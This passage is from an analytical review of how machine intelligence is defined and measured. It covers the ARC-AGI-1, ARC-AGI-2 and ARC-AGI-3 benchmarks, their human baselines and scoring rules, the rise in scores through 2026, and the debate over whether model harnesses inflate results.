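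Bennett also says that both definitions equate simplicity with generality. This is fair to Legg and Hutter but not to Chollet, who used an example of three points on a line to warn that the simplest program may fail to generalise. Bennett recommends choosing the hypothesis that restricts behaviour least while meeting the requirements. In experiments with binary arithmetic, this improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over choosing the simplest hypothesis, which is consistent with Chollet's warning.

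### Generality without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue against trying to measure intelligence. They argue that the concept has no stable definition, and that models with higher scores on the ARC tests are not reliably better at practical tasks or more popular with users on LMArena, a site that ranks models by human preference. Some systems could do well at many tasks because the tasks make similar demands, without any hidden quality called intelligence.

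They would measure generality instead, starting with a system's expected score on tasks drawn at random from some distribution Q. If Q covers a wide range of ordinary work, Broad ranks far above Quick. They calculate that the error in the estimate falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so testing on four times as many tasks should halve it. This assumes that the evaluator draws the tasks independently from Q, but Bean and colleagues found that few benchmarks for language models use random sampling.

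An average can hide how a system fails, so Dhar and colleagues also look at how success changes with difficulty. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to 20. They succeed equally often overall, but the first is more predictable. Let ψ(h) be the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ the average difficulty of the successes. The spread S and generality Γ are then

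S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh and Γ = 1/S.

The first model's Γ is about 0.11, twice the second's. But a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets a Γ of about 3.5, more than 30 times the first model's. Γ is therefore informative only alongside a measure of the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve.

Their evidence counts against a simple reading of ARC scores, since Chollet himself says a benchmark should predict success on real tasks. But LMArena is a weak standard for comparison, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or flattery.

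A more serious problem is that generality in this sense is not adaptability. Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who cares about generality trains the robot on all three sports, and it does well. Another trains a robot on only handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The example shows that broad training is better than narrow training, but the successful robot never meets a sport it has not trained for.

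Gignac and Szodorai reserve the word "intelligence" for the capacity to achieve novel goals. When a system does well on a test because it was trained on similar tasks, they call this artificial achievement or expertise. On this view, most of what Broad can do is achievement. Quick shows some intelligence whenever it solves a puzzle with a new rule, though only within one narrow area.

This is close to Chollet's view but requires less of an evaluator, who has to show only that a goal is new to the system, not how many bits of the solution the system already had. It is still difficult to apply to a model trained on much of the internet. Novelty also comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no distinction hides.

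### How the definitions rank the two systems

| Definition | What an evaluator would measure | Which ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Skill gained relative to priors and experience | Depends on the scope: Quick on grid puzzles, Broad on the ten new tasks |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward in all computable environments, weighted by simplicity | Broad, unless the reference machine is chosen to favour Quick |
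| Morris and colleagues | Level of performance, and breadth | Broad as a general system; Quick may have a higher level as a narrow one |
| Wang | Adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources | No clear ranking: Quick needs less, Broad adapts more widely |
| Pfister and Jud | Efficiency, diversity of goals and worlds, and knowledge used | No ranking without weights |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Speed of learning useful new tasks | Depends on which tasks are useful |
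| Bennett | Which system completes all of the other's tasks and more | No ranking: each does something the other cannot |
| Dhar and colleagues | Average performance and reliability across tasks | Broad, if the tasks are varied |
| Gignac and Szodorai | Success at novel goals, apart from trained achievement | Quick on new puzzles; Broad for achievement |

Broad ranks higher under definitions that count what a system can already do, while Quick ranks higher under those that give less credit for preparation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which question to ask. A company that needs translations tomorrow should prefer Broad, and a researcher looking for a better learning method should study Quick.

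Some definitions still serve their purpose better than others. Chen judges them by Carnap's four criteria: a definition should be similar to the everyday concept, exact, fruitful (leading to tests and general laws) and simple, with simplicity mattering least. Carnap also thought that numerical concepts are usually more fruitful than comparative ones, and that both are more fruitful than concepts that only sort things into classes. But he warned that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity exactly and then dropped it because it turned out to have no lawful connection to anything else.

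Legg and Hutter's formula is exact once a reference machine is chosen, but nobody can calculate it. Wang's definition is simple and popular but gives no score. Bennett's rule gives clear comparisons, but few of them. Dhar and colleagues' measure is the easiest to use, but it departs from what people usually mean by intelligence, since a system could score well without learning anything new.

Chen criticizes defining intelligence as learning efficiency because it relies on unlimited data and computing power, but this misreads Chollet, who warns that unlimited training data lets developers raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Chen includes the benefit because two people may both foresee rain and only one of them take an umbrella. But measuring benefit is open to an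 objection that Chen raises against definitions based on reward. A person may play a game for enjoyment while a machine plays for points, and there is no common unit for comparing what they gain.

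## Puzzles with unseen rules: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published a test with his definition in 2019. It was a collection of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which he later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Thousands of teams have since tried to write programs that solve the puzzles or their harder successors.

Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, that illustrate an unstated rule for turning an input into an output. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new input, and every cell must be correct. AI systems usually receive the ten colours as the digits 0 to 9.

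Most real grids are larger, but a single row is enough to show how a puzzle works. In this invented example, 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 2 2 2 |
| Example 2 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 | 2 2 2 0 1 1 |
| Example 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 0 2 2 0 1 0 |
| Test | 1 0 1 1 1 1 | ? |

In the first example, the right-hand block of blue cells turns red. In the second, the left-hand block does, so the rule can't be that the right-hand block always changes. Both of those blocks have three cells, but a block of two turns red in the third example, so the rule can't require three cells either. The longest blue block turns red in all three examples, so the answer is 1 0 2 2 2 2.

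### Core knowledge, hidden puzzles and human scores

Solving this puzzle requires no language or facts about the world, but the solver has to treat touching blue cells as one object and compare the sizes of objects. These abilities are part of core knowledge, which children typically acquire before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. ARC is designed for test-takers who understand objects, counting, simple arithmetic and basic geometry, such as symmetry and whether shapes connect. A set of 400 public training puzzles demonstrates all these concepts so that a machine can learn them before the test.

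Chollet's list of priors may be incomplete. Pfister and Jud point out that several puzzles use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which the list omits. Others use multiplication, which can be derived from addition, so it is unclear whether it counts as core knowledge. These gaps matter little to people, who already have the missing concepts, but they make it harder to say exactly what a machine needs to start with.

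The puzzles that count towards official scores are secret. ARC-AGI-1 has 100 "private" puzzles, which competition entries must solve offline, and 100 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models. The semi-private set is less secure because its puzzles have to pass through the companies' servers. ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, has 120 of each.

Entrants could learn a little about ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles each time they changed a program and saw whether its score rose. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that organisers gave entrants about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles over four competitions. In the ARC-AGI-2 competitions, entrants see only their scores on the semi-private puzzles until the contest ends, and scores on the private puzzles decide the winners.

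Two people tested the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, also cite a New York University study in which ten online workers attempted each public evaluation puzzle. For 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten succeeded, but the average score was 64%.

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested 407 people in a conference room, paying them $5 for each puzzle they solved plus an attendance fee. It kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it. The foundation can therefore say that humans as a group solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but individuals solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. Their scores were not clearly related to occupation or to experience with programming or mathematics, which suggests that the puzzles do not depend much on specialist training.

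ARC withholds the items and the rule that solves each one, which are two of the five things an evaluator can settle in advance. The other three are still fixed. The goal is always to produce the correct output grid, the representation is coloured cells, and the evaluator chooses the problems.

### From 21% to 91%

The best scores rose slowly for four years and then very quickly:

| Date | System | Test | Score |
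|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | 21% |
| 2023 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 30% |
| November 2024 | The ARChitects, prize winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87.5% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, prize winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's "Fields Model" | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

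The first two figures come from Pfister and Jud. The foundation's own reports give 20% for 2020 and 33% for 2023. A team called MindsAI reached 55.5% in 2024 but did not publish its code, so it could not win a prize.

OpenAI's o3 did not face the same limits as entries in the 2024 competition, which could each use about $10 of computing in total. Pfister and Jud put the cost of o3's best run at about $346,000, or $3,460 per puzzle, while Chollet and colleagues later estimated $20,000 per puzzle. With less computing, the o3 preview scored about 76%. The version OpenAI released to the public scored 53% at its medium setting.

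Nearly every system's score was low again on ARC-AGI-2. The public version of o3 scored 3%, and the ARChitects' 2024 program, which got 56% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, scored 2.5%. The puzzles had the same format but more complicated rules. In one puzzle, small coloured rectangles with holes in them show which colour to use for shapes with the same number of holes. Other puzzles apply several rules at once, or require steps that depend on the result of the previous step.

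That difficulty lasted less than two years. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% for 2026, the contest's last year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed it in the 4 December results, with Chen first at 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score for the hidden puzzles. All the winning programs run offline, and their code is public.

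### Pfister and Jud's objection

In response to o3's score, Pfister and Jud argue that ARC puzzles have two features that make them much easier than most problems people face.

Pfister and Jud argue that ARC supplies a ready-made representation of each problem. Someone planning a journey, by contrast, first has to decide what matters, such as money, time or comfort, and only then can compare routes. Pfister and Jud call the first stage exploration and the second exploitation, and consider exploration much harder. They argue that ARC requires only exploitation, because every rule combines operations from a small, finite set, such as mirroring a grid or recolouring an object.

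Each puzzle also has one right answer, and a solver can check a proposed rule on the examples before submitting an answer. In the puzzle about blue blocks, two wrong guesses do no harm, and a computer can make millions just as safely. But someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver who experiments may crash. Simulation helps only if people already know enough about the situation to simulate it accurately.

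Together, these features allow what Pfister and Jud call "massive trialling" of known operations. They conclude that o3's score came from using knowledge and computing power to search the possible solutions effectively, not from intelligence.

### Did the winners use trial and error?

The program that won the 2020 ARC competition tried combinations of grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Its author, who competed as icecuber, had written the set of operations. Other entrants used variations on the same method. When the organisers pooled all the entries, they found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one entry.

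Blind search works only when rules are short. A program with 100 operations to choose from has 10,000 possible two-step rules to try, but 10 billion five-step rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps. icecuber's program scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules are longer.

Search without a neural network can still do better than that. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a program that searches for the combination of operations that describes a puzzle most compactly. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. So known operations account for some of the puzzles, but far fewer than 91%.

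The prize winners of 2024 and 2025 used language models that predicted the output grid directly, rather than searching through combinations of predefined operations. The models trained on synthetic puzzles and then on the test puzzle's own examples, so this method still depends on having examples to learn from. Because the models did not need to write down a rule, there was no rule to check. The ARChitects instead preferred answers that stayed the same when their program altered the puzzle in ways that should not matter.

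Another approach uses a language model to propose solutions and checks them against the puzzle's examples. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had GPT-4o repair the most promising ones. This method scored 43% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Jeremy Berman's later system proposed rules in English instead, tested them and revised the best. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists Berman's scores as 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

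*ARC Prize 2025* reports that the company Poetiq used such a procedure to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The Decoder reports an objection that the method was specific to ARC and might not transfer to practical work. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was meant for general use.

By 2026, leading entries could do this within the competition's limits. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. It works as follows:

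1. Several copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, work on a puzzle separately.
2. Each copy writes programs that might turn the inputs into the outputs, and tests them.
3. A further stage, the "refiner", inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers.

Much of the work went into making a model with 176 billion parameters small and fast enough to run on four graphics processors. Frieder removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at low precision. The score was not due to any single component.

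These systems support half of Pfister and Jud's analysis. Greenblatt's, Berman's and Frieder's methods all depend on testing rules against the examples, and none would work on a problem where the first attempt had to be right. But "massive trialling of predefined operations" no longer accurately describes how the best systems solve the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1. Frieder's entry had twelve hours for 240 harder puzzles, an average of three minutes each. In that time it could test only a tiny fraction of 100 million programs, so most of the improvement must have come from better guesses.

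Pfister and Jud could reply that the guesses are better because of earlier training, which the competition limits don't cover. That is fair, and the training would count as priors under Chollet's formula. But that doesn't show that no intelligence was involved. Chollet suggested in 2019 that a neural network could guide a search through programs, and people also solve these puzzles by guessing and checking. A good solver differs from icecuber's program by needing fewer guesses.

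### Overfitting to the format

Overfitting normally means that a system has learned its training examples in such detail that it does badly on new ones. A secret test set should expose this. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a form of overfitting that a secret test set does not expose. If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model that can reason a little and has trained on a lot of public ARC material may do well on both without being able to adapt to anything very different.

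Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which recognised ARC from the layout of the numbers in the prompt. The foundation's prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those digits.

This shows that the model knew the format, not that it had seen the hidden puzzles. Similarly, someone who has done thousands of crosswords by the same setter knows which tricks to expect, and will finish a new one much faster than an equally clever beginner. The foundation believes such familiarity raises scores, but says it cannot measure by how much or tell whether developers intended it.

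ARC-AGI-2 took its 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and kept the same grids and colours, although it was meant to be a fresh challenge. By December 2026, developers had been studying the format for seven years. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions to that year's two competitions, one of which used the interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3. Private scoring protects Chen's 91.25% from the repeated probing that affected the first test, but developers still had the advantage of knowing what kind of puzzle to expect.

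### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also get the right output grid by using a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* by asking three models to state their rules as well as their answers.

ConceptARC is a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". When the puzzles were written as digits, o3 solved 77.1% in one attempt at medium effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 60.2%. People who saw the puzzles as pictures solved 73.0%. On accuracy alone, o3 did slightly better than people.

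The researchers then sorted the stated rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit. In one puzzle, the output is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, put them in order and choose the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it depended on which digits happened to stand for the colours.

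In another puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule also fitted the examples, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

Beger and colleagues found that the best models' rules frequently relied on unintended patterns like these, and captured the intended ideas considerably less often than people's rules did. Accuracy therefore overstated how well the models understood the puzzles. A model could state one rule and use another, but in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the answer matched the stated rule.

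The way the puzzles are presented is partly to blame. Nobody looking at a picture would think to rank red above blue, but a solver given a list of digits has good reason to consider their order. When the models were given the puzzles as pictures instead, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could run Python code. Yet a substantial share of the rules the models gave were the intended ones. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or failed to carry out a rule they had described correctly, so accuracy with pictures understated how often they had found the intended rule.

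More test grids for each puzzle would catch many of the unintended rules, since a rule that works by coincidence should soon fail. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to eight language models with downloadable weights. The best one, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

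The models seem to find a reliable rule for some puzzles, while on others their rule works only sometimes or they make mistakes in applying it. If a model either always applied the right rule to a puzzle or never did, the two figures would be about the same. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The actual result lies between these two cases. These were fairly small models, and the strongest current ones might be much more consistent.

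Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or removing an object, produced similar patterns even when their rules were quite different. The patterns grouped together less clearly for puzzles that shared a broader idea, such as "inside and outside". This is evidence that the models form reusable abstractions, and it fits Pfister and Jud's view that solving ARC largely means choosing and combining operations.

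### New rules for a familiar kind of problem

A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is much better evidence of adaptability than Deep Blue's chess was, because Chen and the other entrants did not know the rules of the hidden puzzles and their programs had to work them out. Chen's program scored 91.25%, better than the foundation's human testers, who solved 66% of the grids they attempted.

The human testers had only a short tutorial, though, while the winning programs came from people who had prepared for this exact format. Scores from early 2025 suggest how much preparation can matter. The ARChitects' program and the public o3 could learn unseen rules, but only within a limited range. Both solved more than half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which use the same kind of grids with more complicated rules.

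The foundation and its critics now largely agree on where current methods work. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, reasoning systems can reliably automate a task when their training covers the subject and the task gives them a way to check their answers. These conditions are close to the features that Pfister and Jud identified in ARC. Many valuable problems meet both conditions, including much of mathematics and programming, so success on ARC has practical significance even if solving the puzzles is not useful in itself.

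The owner of the failing shop isn't given three examples of similar shops before and after a rescue, and each wrong guess costs money.

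## Games with unstated goals: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles of earlier versions with short video games that come without instructions or solved examples. The player has to find out by playing what each control does and what counts as winning. Wasted actions, including wrong guesses, lower the score.

LS20, one of the public games, shows new players only coloured shapes and doesn't explain the rules. The player moves a small square around a tiled floor. The screen shows the symbol the player is carrying and a second symbol inside a box. Stepping on a cross-shaped marker rotates the carried symbol, and the player finishes the level by entering the box once the two symbols match. A yellow bar shrinks with every move, and the player loses one of three lives if it runs out.

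### How the designers built the games

Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player sees the current picture, sometimes after a short animation, and takes one action. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The controls are some subset of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes games that require only core knowledge, which here includes gravity, bouncing and the idea that some objects pursue goals. The design rules ban letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The games' public names are four-character codes because a descriptive title might reveal the goal. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

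The designers also had to prevent programs from winning by luck. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then explored those actions, which could lead to a win by chance. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. For the final version, the designers aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed easier tutorials. Random play beats the first level of LS20 about once in 355 tries.

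The finished games are divided into 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. The semi-private and private sets are used as in the earlier tests. The public games only demonstrate the format, and the foundation does not report official scores on them. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

It is unclear how public scores compare with hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as significantly harder, but ARC Prize later described the public games as harder than the semi-private ones in its testing policy.

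### The human baseline

The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game once, with no instructions and a soft limit of 20 minutes. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two people completed every level.

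As with ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's report that humans can solve 100% of the games applies to people as a group. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official play logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. A score of 100% therefore means matching the typical successful player on every level. This is a harder standard than matching the typical player, because the baseline excludes people who gave up.

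### How the scoring works

Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the agent takes. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

and an unfinished level scores zero. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow a score of 132%, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%.

Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, but it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. The final score is the average over all games.

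In this invented six-level game, the human baseline for the first level is 20 actions and the agent takes 40:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 45 | 30 | 115% (capped) | 4 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 60 | 75 | 64% | 5 | 3.20 |
| 6 | 70 | unfinished | 0% | 6 | 0 |

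The weighted scores add up to 11.97 and the weights to 21, so the agent scores 57% for the game. It finished levels worth 15 of the 21 points, so it could not have scored more than 71.4% however efficiently it played them.

The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that the human baseline is noisy and that the formula squares the ratio "for no reason". The designers say they squared it to distinguish near-human play more clearly from much worse play. Without squaring, an agent that took twice as many actions as people would still score 50%. But momom2 is right that squaring makes the score most informative near human level. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as people scores 1%, which is hard to tell apart from failure.

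To limit costs, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the median human. The foundation calls the cutoff's effect negligible, since finishing the level at that point would earn only 4%. But the levels come in order, so a model stopped on level 2 also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

### Is action efficiency learning efficiency?

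Reasoning does not count as an action, so an agent could simulate the game for an hour before each move without lowering its score.

*ARC-AGI-3* presents the action count as a single stand-in for data, time, computing and risk. It is a reasonable stand-in for data and risk, because each action produces one new observation and may lose the player a life, but not for computing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $18,817 to run on the 55 semi-private games in its best test, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers at most about $21 per game. ARC Prize does plot cost beside the score.

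Counting actions but not thought makes sense where experiments are slow. A chemist whose experiments take a month each should be willing to think for days to avoid one. But the action count also mixes learning a game with playing it well. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions, and someone who already understood the game could finish in 12. One agent works out the rules in 2 actions and then takes a clumsy route of 18. Another needs 8 actions to learn the rules and then takes the best route. Both score 100%, although the first learned the rules in a quarter as many actions. Having both replay the level would show the difference, since the first would presumably take 18 actions again and the second 12.

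Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that efficient performance does not show what an agent learned or whether it revised its beliefs for the right reason. An agent may revise the part of its theory that a surprising result contradicted, or it may keep trying things until one works. Kim and Kim propose deliberately changing the evidence and observing how the agent responds. Halfway through the game LS20, for example, an evaluator could change what the cross-shaped marker does. An agent that was following the evidence should then revise only its belief about the marker.

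The action count is still better evidence of learning efficiency than accuracy on a fixed test, though it makes no deduction for priors.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Even in a ten-level game, a model that matched people on the tutorial alone would earn 1.8%, so squaring cannot explain scores this low. These models were mostly failing the tutorial, which is the easiest level, or finishing it very inefficiently.

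Scores then rose quickly. The standard harness in this table is ARC Prize's own minimal software for connecting a model to the games, and the provider's harness uses memory features designed by the company that made the model:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
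| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down how each game worked as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves.

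As of December 2026, ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness used. The standard-harness figures for the last three models in the table come from Faisal. Faisal's provider-harness figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those on the page.

Scores rose similarly in the competition, where entries must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* gives the leading entry's score at the first milestone, in June, as 1.21. In December Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, though nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder's entry reached 75.56% on the leaderboard shown during the contest. Its agents test ideas about a game with short runs of actions, and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas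 and reusable programs. The model's weights do not change in response to the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its notes and current context.

GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Much of that gap depended on what earlier information the harness kept available to the model.

### OpenAI's two settings

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes or memory, and carries out its actions. At launch, the ARC Prize Foundation refused to report official scores for systems with harnesses designed for ARC-AGI-3, because it wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who built software for this test.

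The foundation also had some experimental evidence. Researchers built harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the whole public set. A harness from Duke University let a model run Python code to search the record of its past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0.0% on another game, BP35. The foundation concluded that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. Its example supports only the weaker conclusion that the gains do not carry over to every unseen game, because TR87 was not one of the three games used to build the harness.

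momom2 compares refusing harnesses to banning models from writing out their reasoning on ARC-AGI-1, and predicted that the games would become easy once developers trained models to build their own harnesses. The foundation partly agreed, since it expected the best general ideas to end up inside the models.

In July, OpenAI questioned whether the official harness was as neutral as it looked. GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten commercial video games, so its 7.8% puzzled the company. OpenAI found two causes in the way the harness handled memory:

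1. After every action, it discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.
2. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest messages. The model then lost its early observations too.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of deleting its start. With both on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

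OpenAI sells the software interface it recommends, so it had a financial interest in this result. But the explanation is plausible, because a person who forgot every plan after each move and kept only a few brief notes would also struggle to learn a new game.

### Which system do the two scores measure?

Since September, ARC Prize has tested some models with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the model provider's own features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

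The standard harness tests how well different models play through the same simple interface, while the adapter tests how well a model plays with the memory its makers designed it to use. Neither isolates the model, because deleting its reasoning affects the result as much as keeping it. The choice of harness can also change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness, but trails it slightly with the providers' harnesses.

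For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and were about 3.66 times as fast. This suggests that with the standard harness, the model used much of its reasoning to recover what it had already worked out.

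OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW notes that Astra used the adapter for that score and Sol did not. Without the adapter, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise over Sol. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence.

TNW's headline goes too far the other way. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, and OpenAI's customers can use the same features for any task. Chollet's standard concerns how much of the solution people supplied, and a general-purpose memory supplies none of it. So 99.9% seems the better estimate of what the whole system can do, while 62.7% is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions.

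Neither score shows how much the model had trained on similar games, which is also uncertain for the static puzzles.

### Harnesses that supply a method

Other harnesses contribute much more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built one that makes a model work rather like a scientist:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened in the game so far.
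3. The model uses the program to search for a plan without spending any actions.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time, and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with Anthropic's ordinary coding software and 99.2% with the Schema harness. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the harness and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full harness. Its score fell to 58.8% when it described the rules in prose instead of a program, and to 52.4% when the harness no longer stopped after a failed prediction. In one level of LS20, a model without that check assumed it could reuse a refuelling station and carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that it was wrong.

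Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to apply their knowledge. The results support this, but people chose the method. Schema contains no solution to any game, and it improved results on two other sets of games with hidden rules. But its method of forming a theory, checking it against all the evidence and stopping when a prediction fails is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. When Astra writes its own rules and shorthand without such a harness, the model deserves more of the credit.

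By July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several purpose-built systems at 99% or more on the public games, one of them for only $400. ARC Prize does not normally verify these scores, and the systems' designers could study the games in advance.

### Did models fail because they could not see?

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception, not planning, limits agents' performance. Models often receive each picture as 4,096 numbers, one per cell, and according to the paper, this format makes it hard to tell which cells belong together.

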